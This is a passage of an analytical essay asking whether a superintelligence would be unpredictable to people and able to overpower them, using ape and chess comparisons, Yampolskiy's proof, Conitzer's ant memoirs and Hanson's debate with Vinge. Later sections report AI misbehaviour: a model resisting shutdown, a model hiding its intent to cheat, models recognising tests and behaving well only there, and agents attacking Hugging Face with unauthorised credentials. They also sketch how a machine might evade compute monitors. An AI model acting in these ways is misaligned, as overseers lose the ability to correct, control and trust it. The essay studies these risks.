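Cantor pointed out that a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, has much the same overall structure and uses neurons that fire at about the same rate. He argued that if such a modest difference left chimpanzees at the mercy of humans, a larger difference between humans and AI should worry people more.

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a kind of superpower that gives its holders almost supernatural control over their surroundings. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky called this "a good description of a human from the perspective of a chimpanzee".

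Yudkowsky then gave an example that involves only people. An air conditioner heats a gas by compressing it, releases the heat outside, and then cools the gas by letting it expand. Someone in 1517 who saw the design could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how a gas's temperature relates to its pressure. He calls this "strong cognitive uncontainability", meaning that one side can win with strategies the other would not recognise as solutions even if someone described them beforehand. He thinks a similar but much larger gap separates humans from chimpanzees.

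The example partly supports premise 4, because it suggests that better science would be enough to surprise people, even without a superior kind of mind. But people in 1517 had the same sort of brains as people today, and a teacher with a pump could have shown them how a gas behaves. Teaching could have remedied their ignorance, unlike a chimpanzee's. The example also fits the critics' view that accumulated knowledge explains much of what people can do.

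MIRI gives several reasons to expect a large gap between people and advanced AI. Humans are a young species, and the width of the birth canal limited how large their brains could grow. A developer, by contrast, can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. In the board game Go, programs took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

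Switching speed is a poor measure of thinking speed, since a computer may need a very large number of switches to do what a few neurons do. Go also has fixed rules, so a program can practise against itself millions of times, but it could not practise running a country that way. Switching speed and Go are still good reasons to doubt that progress would stop at the human level, but they don't show how far it would go or whether the resulting gap would be like the one between people and gorillas.

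### A novice against a champion

Another argument for premises 4 and 5 does not depend on the comparison with apes. As *What is Vingean uncertainty?* explains, an ordinary chess player who faces the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen or the program Stockfish will almost certainly lose. The player can be confident of this without knowing which moves will beat them. Anyone who could predict Carlsen's move in every position could play those moves and be as strong as Carlsen.

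Early in his career, Vernor Vinge wrote a story about a chimpanzee with artificially enhanced intelligence, then tried to write a similar one about a human. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of the rejection letter from the editor John Campbell, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation fails once minds greater than our own exist. In 1993, he described science-fiction writers running into an "opaque wall" across the future.

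Yudkowsky draws the narrower conclusion that as an opponent becomes more intelligent, we become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will achieve its goal. Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote extensively, explicitly rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds greater than their own. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win.

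A thought experiment in the same article shows that this confidence contains information that a forecast of individual moves does not. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5 per cent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. Now suppose you thought a move unlikely because it looked bad. Your prospects improve if RandomBlue plays it, but if Deep Blue does, you have probably missed something and your prospects are worse than you thought.

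The same reasoning lets proponents predict a superintelligence's convergent goals without predicting its particular actions. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes two people who go further in answering Vinge. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics would still let people rule out some futures.

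How much the chess argument proves depends on the size of the difference in skill. Under the standard rating system for chess, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

According to *Chess and Informatics*, Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5. An advantage of about 58 rating points would predict that score, but it would not justify much confidence about any single game. The expected score per game rises to 0.91 with an advantage of 400 points and 0.99 with 800. Someone rated 1,000 points below Carlsen should expect less than half a point from 100 games. The argument that superior intelligence would overpower people is therefore very strong if the gap is huge but fairly weak if it is small, and nobody has a rating scale for conflicts between people and machines.

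How much superior intelligence helps also depends on the contest. In noughts and crosses, a person who knows the right moves can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Arbital accepts that the argument may fail in very simple and closed settings like this. The world as a whole is neither simple nor closed, but people understand some parts of it very well. For example, they can be confident that no amount of intelligence will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry.

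Chess also gives both players equal forces, whereas a new AI system would start with few resources of its own. Critics who doubt that intelligence brings power emphasize this difference. And being unable to predict someone's moves isn't always a sign of inferiority. In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, and he can't predict the turns but is confident of arriving. The friend need not be more intelligent, but only know the streets better. The chess player, however, loses because the opponent is more skilled and is trying to beat him.

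### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to have proved a version of premise 4. He argues that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. His proof, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats unchanged, is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
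2. The person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The first difficulty is that the conclusion rules out very little. It says only that nobody can predict every decision a machine makes, so someone who foresaw 999 out of 1,000 would not contradict the proof. Safety would then depend on the decision that person missed, which could be a harmless choice of words or an attack on a power station.

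Step 3 is also doubtful, because people can know what a machine will do without being able to work out for themselves what it should do. The machine might announce its plans truthfully. Its designers might have made it follow a simple rule, such as stopping whenever its operators ask, and could then predict that it would stop. A person who ran an exact copy on the same inputs could also see what it would decide, just as a weak chess player can win by copying Stockfish's moves from a screen.

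Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* avoids most of these objections because it makes a narrower claim, which covers only settings too complicated for perfect play and only what people can predict "without machine aid". A reader commented that someone could in principle carry out Deep Blue's calculations with pen and paper. That is true, but working out even the first move would take far longer than the game. A fast enough copy of the system would avoid the delay, but running a copy of a dangerous system might itself be dangerous, and the copy would need exactly the inputs the original was going to receive.

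Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance, and says that even developers who don't know a system's plan may know its goals. He still concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, which doesn't follow from the proof. A programmer may be able to prove that a program never writes outside its own part of a computer's memory without knowing what it will write there. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, by which no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. But the theorem doesn't rule out proving that one particular program is safe in one particular respect. Doing this for a very large neural network that acts in the outside world would be far harder, and his conclusion could be right for that reason.

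Part of the argument still holds in rich and competitive settings. If people could work out each of a superintelligence's best moves unaided, they wouldn't need it. Plans that depend on predicting its particular actions are therefore likely to fail, but limiting what any of its actions could achieve may still work.

### Conitzer's ants

In all these comparisons, the stronger side is an opponent or doesn't care about the weaker one. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, instead considers a machine that does what people tell it. He thinks a superintelligence would have options that no human had ever imagined. He can't give examples, because he is human, so he asks what would happen if ants had somehow been able to make humans serve them. The humans would have to do what the ants themselves wanted, not what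 people think is good for ants.

He tells the story through seven short memoirs by such humans. In the first, they build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. When a disease spreads through the colonies, the humans don't know what to do, because nobody wanted them to study anything. In the second, the humans can act as they like and enjoy killing anteaters near a colony. So they cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals beside the ants and spear them, usually in time to protect the ants. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm.

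Later memoirs try to prevent this by restricting the humans, and each restriction has a cost:

| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Study the world, but help only in the old ways | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it |
| Tell the ants things, but not act | They can report where food is, but can't explain infection |
| Act, but only in ways that ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away from the colony but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse |
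| Do anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They expand across the galaxy to protect ants who never leave Earth |

In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand everything humans do. The council decides that some ants would want to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because an ant that understood space travel would hardly be an ant.

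Conitzer uses the ants to add to premise 4 his expectation that people might never be able to know what had happened to them, a possibility that the gorilla and chess comparisons don't raise. A chess novice can't find the champion's move but understands it when he sees it, since he knows the rules and all the legal moves. Even Russell's catalyst is easy to understand once described. Conitzer also shows that this kind of surprise doesn't require a hostile or disobedient machine. The ants' instructions go wrong because the ants have to express them in their own concepts.

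Conitzer knows that the comparison is strained, since ants could never have gained control of humans and did not engineer them. He says he is interested only in what success would look like, not in how to achieve it. That is a fair defence of the story as a way to examine proposals for safe AI, but it makes the story poor evidence that a real superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above ants.

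Conitzer admits that much depends on whether a superintelligence would understand things that people can't learn to understand. If it understood every subject only about as well as a talented person could after a lifetime of study, people could still contribute usefully to decisions, with effort and some help from AI. Critics of premise 4 think human understanding can keep growing through language, culture and help from AI. Conitzer finds this fairly plausible, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that people can learn to understand everything important. As evidence for doubt, he points out that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. Unlike an ant faced with an anteater farm, though, they can still use the theory to make very accurate predictions.

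A smaller gap could still leave people in danger. Conitzer thinks it more realistic to imagine a system far better than people at a few things and worse at others. Such a system might design and release a lethal organism before anyone could respond, even if it developed no new scientific theories and couldn't keep itself running for a year. People could easily understand that danger in advance and might still fail to stop it.

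## Whether people could understand and anticipate a superior intelligence

In Conitzer's example, ants could not understand an anteater farm even after humans had built one beside them. If people were equally unable to understand a superintelligence, there would be little point in studying it. The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks people would not be so limited, because they can already reason about the world in general terms, which ants and apes can't do at all.

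### A step that happens only once

Chimpanzees beat people at some mental tasks, including certain maze video games. Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, therefore doesn't think a general difference in cleverness explains the gap between the species. He points to three more specific differences: people can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from one another, and cooperate well within their groups. Over time these gave people symbolic language, and with it science. They also gave people technology that improves from one generation to the next, though that has more to do with power than with foresight.

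Any educated person can learn roughly how life developed on Earth or why no spaceship could outrun light, but no chimpanzee can. Vinding calls this a "zero-to-one" difference and argues that nobody can repeat it. Astronomers already predict the planets' motions very accurately, so a superintelligence could improve those predictions only slightly. Biologists could discover evolution by natural selection only once. Later theories may be more accurate and sophisticated, but he expects none to matter as much as the change from having no theories to having many.

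He adds that most of this change happened long after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Early humans presumably could have learned mathematics about as well as people today, but nobody could teach it to them.

The argument is right that a species can go from no science to some science only once, but that doesn't rule out a different step, in some ability that people lack entirely. A chimpanzee could not have identified language as something it lacked. The examples also favour Vinding, because people understand planetary motion far better than they understand how a brain stores a memory or why a drug helps one patient and not another. A superintelligence could learn a great deal in these less understood subjects without any new kind of thought.

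### Hanson's reply to the goldfish comparison

Vinge argued in 1993 that people could not see past the creation of superhuman minds. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked 34 people to comment on this claim for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Much of the debate was about whether such minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish.

Hanson disputes the comparison with goldfish. In a passage that Vinding quotes, he argues that goldfish don't understand people mainly because they can't understand anything abstractly. In his view, once a mind can think abstractly, how well it understands another mind depends on how much it knows about minds in general, and people know quite a lot from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animals.

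Two months earlier, in the email *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) suggested how to use this knowledge. People could imagine a "zoo" of possible minds, each with its own strengths and weaknesses, and work out when someone could build each kind and which kinds competition would favour. They would get many details wrong, but he expected their predictions to become less clear gradually, as predictions usually do. Anyone who expects an abrupt limit instead has to suppose that people can't grasp the important ideas about minds.

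Hanson was agreeing with Damien Sullivan, another member of the mailing list, who had pointed out that the theory of computation implies that no program can perform a calculation that is strictly impossible for people. Hanson accepted that people are slow and forgetful, but thought that enough of them, given enough time, could understand almost anything important.

The weak point in Hanson's argument is its reliance on people having "enough time". The suggestion that someone could work out Deep Blue's moves with pen and paper has the same weakness. Hanson's argument is a much stronger reply to the claim that people could never understand a superintelligence than to the claim that they would not understand it soon enough.

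Having more people work on understanding a superior intelligence helps only to a limited extent. In an email exchange among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Sullivan remarked that reportedly no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. Engineers can still predict fairly well what a 747 will do, because different people understand different parts of it. That works because people designed the parts separately and wrote down what each was for, which nobody did for the weights of a neural network.

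### The limits on any possible mind

The novelist and former software engineer Ramez Naam made a bolder claim than Hanson's. In a passage from 2010 that Vinding quotes, he takes the extreme case of a Matrioshka brain, a computer built around a star to use all of its energy. Naam says he can use mathematics to describe the limits on its computing power, and the speed of light to show that several such machines would have to wait for one another's messages. He also expects, based on game theory and evolutionary theory, that different patterns of information inside the machine would compete for its finite resources and that some would become parasites.

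The first of these calculations is short. The Sun gives out about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ joules a second. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so a machine that ran on all the Sun's power at that temperature could erase at most

$$\frac{3.8 \times 10^{26}}{2.9 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{47}$$

bits a second. A colder machine could do more, and some kinds of computing avoid erasing bits, but physics also describes those cases. No chimpanzee could set a comparable limit on a human city.

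Naam also thinks that if human history ever had a point beyond which nobody could see, it was the development of complex symbolic reasoning. People who lived before it could not have understood life today. He argues that people today can understand more about what might happen in 10 million years than those earlier people could have understood about life a few tens of thousands of years after their time.

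The word "singularity" has encouraged the view that people could not foresee what would follow the arrival of a superior intelligence. *Redefining the Coming Singularity* (2017) quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled discussing with John von Neumann a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The phrase describes a great change but does not address whether people could predict what came after it. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam accepts that digital minds as capable as people would be a very big deal, but denies that they would make the future impossible to foresee.

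*Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* is a published debate between the journalist George Dvorsky and Naam over whether superhuman machines would create "a blind spot in our predictive thinking". Dvorsky believed they would, but he was also willing to drop the word "singularity", because it describes what people don't know and he thought a picture of the future was slowly becoming clearer.

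### How much Vinge gave up

Vinge had already moved some way towards his critics in his 1998 replies, where he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he was more confident that progress made by such minds would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object much to the milder claim.

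Hanson and Vinge ended up fairly close to agreement. Hanson still disliked the word "unknowable" because he thought it stopped capable people from thinking about the subject. He cited the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared using the word to ending a discussion by saying that something is the will of God. Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation, and that it would be a matter of life and death if superhuman intelligence arrived gradually.

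Vinge also described a kind of superhuman mind that he found increasingly plausible. Its self-aware part might be no deeper than a person's, but the mind would have extraordinarily good intuition because it would do a vast amount of work outside its awareness. People could perhaps follow a conversation with it, and even its decisions, without understanding where its best ideas came from.

### Why knowing the limits doesn't reveal the plan

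The figure of $10^{47}$ bits a second limits what a machine around the Sun could do, but it doesn't help predict what the machine would compute. Similarly, a general could use the speed of light to calculate how soon an enemy's radio message could arrive, but not what orders it would contain.

Naam himself gives a good example of this when he argues that AI will improve more slowly than Vinge expected. Schrödinger's equation describes how atoms and molecules behave, but solving it exactly for more than a few electrons takes so much computing that chemists use approximations instead. They have known the equation for a century and still have to make many molecules to find out how those molecules behave. The same difficulty would limit a superintelligence's foresight as well as people's. But the superintelligence would need to find only one useful molecule, and people trying to anticipate it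 would have to guess which one.

General theories did not enable earlier people to predict what later technology would do, either. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, from the 1860s, covers radio, radar and the microwave oven. A physicist of the time who had mastered it could not have used it to list those inventions, let alone predict how radio would change politics.

People can fail to foresee even things they are able to understand. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits a nucleus releases more neutrons. Rutherford was intelligent enough and knew enough physics to understand this idea in minutes, but he had not thought of it.

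This suggests that people facing a superintelligence might be less like apes than like the early humans in Vinding's account, who lacked only a teacher. If so, they could learn to understand it, given enough time and a machine that explained itself honestly. That ability to learn would help them much less against a machine that used its discoveries before anyone else had heard of them.

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the 1998 discussion, argued that people might be able to draw simple conclusions about a superintelligence, and so predict the things that matter to them, while understanding almost nothing of its mental life. A butterfly has no idea what a human is, but it flies away from large animals, and this is a successful prediction because some humans try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done very well among people for the same reason.

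His examples depend on evolution, though. Butterflies flee because, over many generations, predators ate the ones that didn't. Such instincts also fail against new threats, such as insecticides, which no insect anticipated. Russell's point that people may get no second attempt with a superintelligence is a serious objection, because they would then lack the trial and error that produced the butterflies' instinct.

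### Predicting ends but not methods

People could predict a superintelligence's goals without predicting its methods, just as a chess novice can expect to lose to a champion without knowing the champion's moves. Proponents can therefore predict that a superintelligence would gather resources, and also say that nobody could predict its actions, without contradicting themselves.

But for most agents resources are a means to something else, so proponents are also predicting methods, though very general ones. General methods are easier to predict because many detailed plans share them. For example, a theorem prover could search for a proof in thousands of ways, nearly all of which use computers.

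This makes the prediction about subgoals reasonable but not certain. A chess beginner can predict that a champion will try to keep her queen, because a queen is useful in almost any position. The prediction is usually right, but it fails when the champion sees a way to win by giving up the queen, and the beginner can't tell beforehand when this will happen. Similarly, a superintelligence might find a way to achieve its goal that needs few resources or makes disabling an off switch unnecessary. The more it knew that people didn't, the more often this could happen.

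The prediction also relies on human science. Bostrom draws on physics and economics to argue that matter and energy would be useful for nearly any goal. Someone who thought human theories would be as little use as a chimpanzee's could not rely on that argument. Proponents therefore need Hanson and Naam to be right about general principles, and can disagree with them only if they conclude that those principles are enough. This position is coherent, but anyone who holds it must give up the claim that a superintelligence would be to people what people are to apes.

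Conitzer argues that people could have anticipated the disasters in the best-known stories about misguided AI, such as the one in which a machine turns everything it can into paperclips. But he thinks people might never understand what a real superintelligence had done to them. If he is right, preparing for the familiar stories could leave people overconfident.

How much the unpredictability of methods matters depends on the kind of defence that people use. Suppose a machine could get extra computing power without permission in 50 different ways, and there is a 95 per cent chance for each that people have thought of it and blocked it. If those chances are independent, the probability that people have blocked all 50 is

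$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08.$$

A machine that could search through all 50 would therefore have a 92 per cent chance of finding one that was open. But if all 50 ways would make some computer draw more electricity, people could watch for them on the electricity meters without having thought of any of them. Predictions about subgoals are most useful in cases like this, because people can use them to choose which quantities to watch, even if they can't imagine how a machine would increase those quantities. The defence fails if the machine can achieve its goal without extra electricity or can tamper with the meters.

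### What people can inspect

People can shape and study AI systems in ways that gorillas could never shape or study loggers. They choose what a model learns from, and they can test it in simulated situations and, to some extent, examine its internal workings. They can also copy it, run it many times with one sentence changed, as Google DeepMind did to find out why Gemini resisted shutdown, and retrain it if they dislike the result. This is a bigger difference from the position of apes than any of Vinding's examples from physics, because it gives people evidence about the particular mind they are trying to predict.

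The evidence that people could understand a superior intelligence is incomplete. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how the network uses them. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps by which one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, produced its answers. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it had often selected a rhyme for the second line before writing it. The researchers could also change the rhyme by altering the model's internal activity, which is good evidence that they had found part of the process. But they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model did.

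Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning is far easier to read, and much of what researchers know about shutdown resistance comes from it. But it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The model somewhat resembles the mind Vinge imagined, which does most of its work outside its accessible part.

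In a second Anthropic study from 2025, researchers slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek about 39 per cent. A model's written reasoning may be more revealing on long and difficult tasks, since the model may be unable to complete them without writing down its plan. But developers can make this reasoning less informative. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

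One problem with tests is that models can sometimes recognise them. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 92 per cent for people. If a system recognised tests more reliably than people do, it could behave well in all of them, and its developers would learn little about what it would do elsewhere.

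Interpretability offers a partial remedy. When Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, they suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and the model then behaved somewhat worse in some cases. The researchers could therefore detect that the model's good behaviour had depended partly on this activity. Models and methods have changed since then, and a method that works on one model may not work on a more capable one.

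People can also have access to a system without using it, as happened when OpenAI was slow to respond to its own agents in the summer of 2026.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became far stronger than any person. Its programmers did not give it the chess concepts it uses, and at first nobody could identify many of them. AlphaZero is therefore a small test of whether people can learn to understand a system that outperforms them.

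Lisa Schut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published such a test in 2023. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from inferior ones it had considered. They discarded patterns they could also find in human games and patterns they could not teach to another neural network by example. Then they showed the remaining ideas to four of the world's best grandmasters. Each player first tried to solve positions that illustrated an idea, then saw what AlphaZero would have played, then tried new positions based on the same idea. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

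The result supports Hanson, since people quickly learned, from examples, some ideas that were new to human chess. It also counts against the view that superhuman skill must be incomprehensible. But only four players took part, and the researchers had deliberately removed the ideas that were hardest to teach, so nobody knows how much of AlphaZero's strength people could learn. The players also studied at leisure, in a game whose rules they knew completely, with a program that had no reason to mislead them. They learned the ideas only after AlphaZero had worked them out, which would have been too late if they had been playing against it.

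## Whether greater intelligence would bring greater power over people

People who lived 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but they had little control over the world. They had fire and spears, but no farms, cities or writing. Humans gained the power to decide what happens to gorillas only much later, without any comparable change in the human brain. This is a problem for the ape analogy, which attributes people's power over other apes to greater intelligence.

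### Knowledge that no one person could work out

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their success mainly to cumulative culture. He supports this partly with cases of intelligent people who lacked it. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and lived on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. They ate large amounts but still grew weak and died, probably because they didn't know how to prepare it. A companion survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

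A group can also lose what it knows. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit in a remote part of north-west Greenland, and the survivors could no longer build kayaks. They went without kayaks for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to build them again.

Henrich uses a thought experiment to compare intelligence with sharing. Each member of a group of "geniuses" has a 10 per cent chance of coming up with a certain invention alone, but has only one friend to learn from. Each "butterfly" has a 0.1 per cent chance but has ten friends. Learning from a friend who has the invention works half the time. If $p$ is the chance of inventing it alone and $n$ is the number of friends, the share $x$ of the group that ends up with the invention satisfies

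$$x = 1-(1-p)\left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right)^n.$$

By this calculation, 18 per cent of the geniuses and 99.9 per cent of the butterflies have the invention. If the geniuses had ten friends each, 99.9 per cent of them would have it too. Once people share well, greater intelligence hardly changes how many of them have the invention, though it shortens the wait for someone to think of it.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes the same point by comparing two people. Alice is a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob is an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from other people's intelligence, accumulated over thousands of years, and from the trade and communication that let him use it.

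### Toddlers and apes

If people were simply cleverer than apes in every way, we might expect even small children to do better at most mental tasks. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but had not started school. The table gives the proportion of correct responses.

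| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| All social tasks | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else do it | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees at dealing with objects but much better at dealing with people. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills later give them most of the abilities that apes lack.

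The social result depends heavily on the last task in the table, which had only three trials but counts for a third of the social score. Without it, the children's average would be about 0.69 and the chimpanzees' about 0.49, so the gap would shrink by almost half. People also designed and ran all the tests. The children did better than the apes at some physical tasks too, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden. Herrmann and colleagues therefore admit that the distinctive human ability might be reasoning about hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* cites other studies in which children outperformed chimpanzees on physical tasks.

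The study also compared toddlers with chimpanzees whose average age was ten. It is good evidence that people are unusually good at social learning from an early age, but it doesn't show that an individual human adult is no more intelligent than an individual ape.

Culture and individual intelligence may also have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) found that Sumatran orangutans in zoos solved problems better than Bornean ones, which are less sociable in the wild. This fits the idea that animals with more chances to learn from one another also evolve to be better at learning alone. If something similar happened to human ancestors, we can't neatly divide the credit for people's success between culture and intelligence.

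### A single example

The LessWrong essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* objects that the ape analogy relies on one case. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than leopards, but leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees have not taken control of the forests where both live. Its author, who claims no expertise, knows of no general tendency for the most intelligent animal in a place to control it. Similarly, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports the surprising finding stated in its title, but ravens have no ape-like hands with which to use those skills.

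The essay suggests that humans crossed a threshold and leaves open whether there is another one above us. Vinding is more confident that there isn't, at least for technology. Many animals use tools, but only humans keep improving the tools that earlier generations left them. He thinks this step, like the start of science, can happen only once. After that, a species can harvest more energy or build bigger memories, but he calls these merely quantitative differences.

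Quantitative differences can still decide a conflict. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 of its opponents and lost about 50 men. Both sides had language, metalworking and technology inherited from many generations, but the British and Egyptian army had much better weapons. Vinding may be right that nothing will repeat the change from apes to humans, but people could lose to an opponent whose advantage over them is much smaller than the one humans have over apes.

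### What AI systems would inherit

Unlike Alice, an AI system does not have to start with nothing, because developers train language models on a large part of what people have written. This makes the argument from culture less reassuring. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doubts that a model trained in 1950, with no internet to learn from, could have done much. If so, AI systems depend on human culture much as people do, and they already have access to a great deal of it.

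AI systems may also be better at passing on what they learn. Another commenter points out that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while copying an AI system might take seconds or minutes. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, one agent's discovery could quickly help hundreds of others. Speed would add to this advantage. One commenter imagines waking up for one day a month while everyone else carries on as usual, and expects to feel overwhelmed after only a few such days. People would be in roughly that position in a world full of AI systems that worked thirty times as fast as humans.

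Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, but she thinks the cultural explanation of human power still gives some reason for doubt. Building the first atomic bombs took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of a mathematician as brilliant as John von Neumann. So we shouldn't expect a machine slightly more intelligent than one person to produce better weapons than a whole society can. This is a strong objection to scenarios where a single, slightly superhuman machine quickly takes over, but a much weaker one to scenarios where a million copies work together.

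She adds that a person's power depends on what society lets them do. An AI system might have no property, no vote and no legal rights, and its owners might keep whatever it earned. She estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which suggests that other advantages matter a lot. But people compete under laws that stop the cleverest from taking what they want. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that nobody had given them, so denying an AI system permission limits its power only if people can enforce the denial.

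### Small gaps in chess

People often picture an intelligence scale on which a village idiot and Einstein are close together and a future AI is far above them both. Vinding tests this picture against chess ratings. A beginner is rated about 300, and Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible player would be rated about 3,600. By these figures, the gap between a beginner and Carlsen is more than three times the gap between Carlsen and the best possible player.

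The standard formula for expected scores shows how much the smaller gap matters. Against a perfect player, Carlsen at his best could expect to score

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(3600-2882)/400}} \approx 0.016$$

points a game. That is about 1.6 points from 100 games, which he could get from three draws and 97 losses. Vinding knows this, and himself gives a figure of about 1.5 per cent.

The calculation undermines any inference that people have little to fear because the best of them are near the top of the scale, though it doesn't refute his claim that human ability in chess covers a wide range. The outcome of a contest depends on the gap between the opponents, and a gap of about a fifth of the whole scale is enough for the best human player to lose nearly every game.

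The wide range of human ability could also give people time to notice and prepare, if AI systems took years to pass through it at strategy or persuasion. In chess, computers took about four decades to progress from beating novices to beating the world champion, using hardware that became about a million times more powerful over that period. But Go programs passed through the professional range in about a year.

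Chess also has a ceiling, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom", and thinks it varies from task to task. For instance, even a superintelligence probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because small errors grow quickly. She guesses there is a lot of headroom overall, but says this isn't obvious.

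### Starting with more pieces

A new AI system would probably start a conflict with far fewer resources than people have. One test of whether greater resources can make up for less skill is a chess game in which a program starts without one of its pieces. In 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon played a match against the program Komodo, which began each game without one of its knights. Smerdon writes in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he blundered away his extra piece in the first game and lost badly. But he won the match 5–1, according to a headline listed in Gwern's *'AI chess' directory*.

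The programs then improved. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a version of the chess program Leela that its developers trained for games in which it starts with fewer pieces. Starting without a knight, it beat grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in 14 of 18 games, drew two and lost two.

Having more time to think made a large difference for the human players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, who started with an extra knight, scored one win, seven draws and six losses against Leela. All six losses came in the ten games where each player had three minutes plus two seconds a move. In the other four games he won one and drew three. Joel Benjamin then played Leela at the slow pace of a normal tournament, and he led 4–3 with one game left, according to a message quoted by Blass (2025) in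 *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*.

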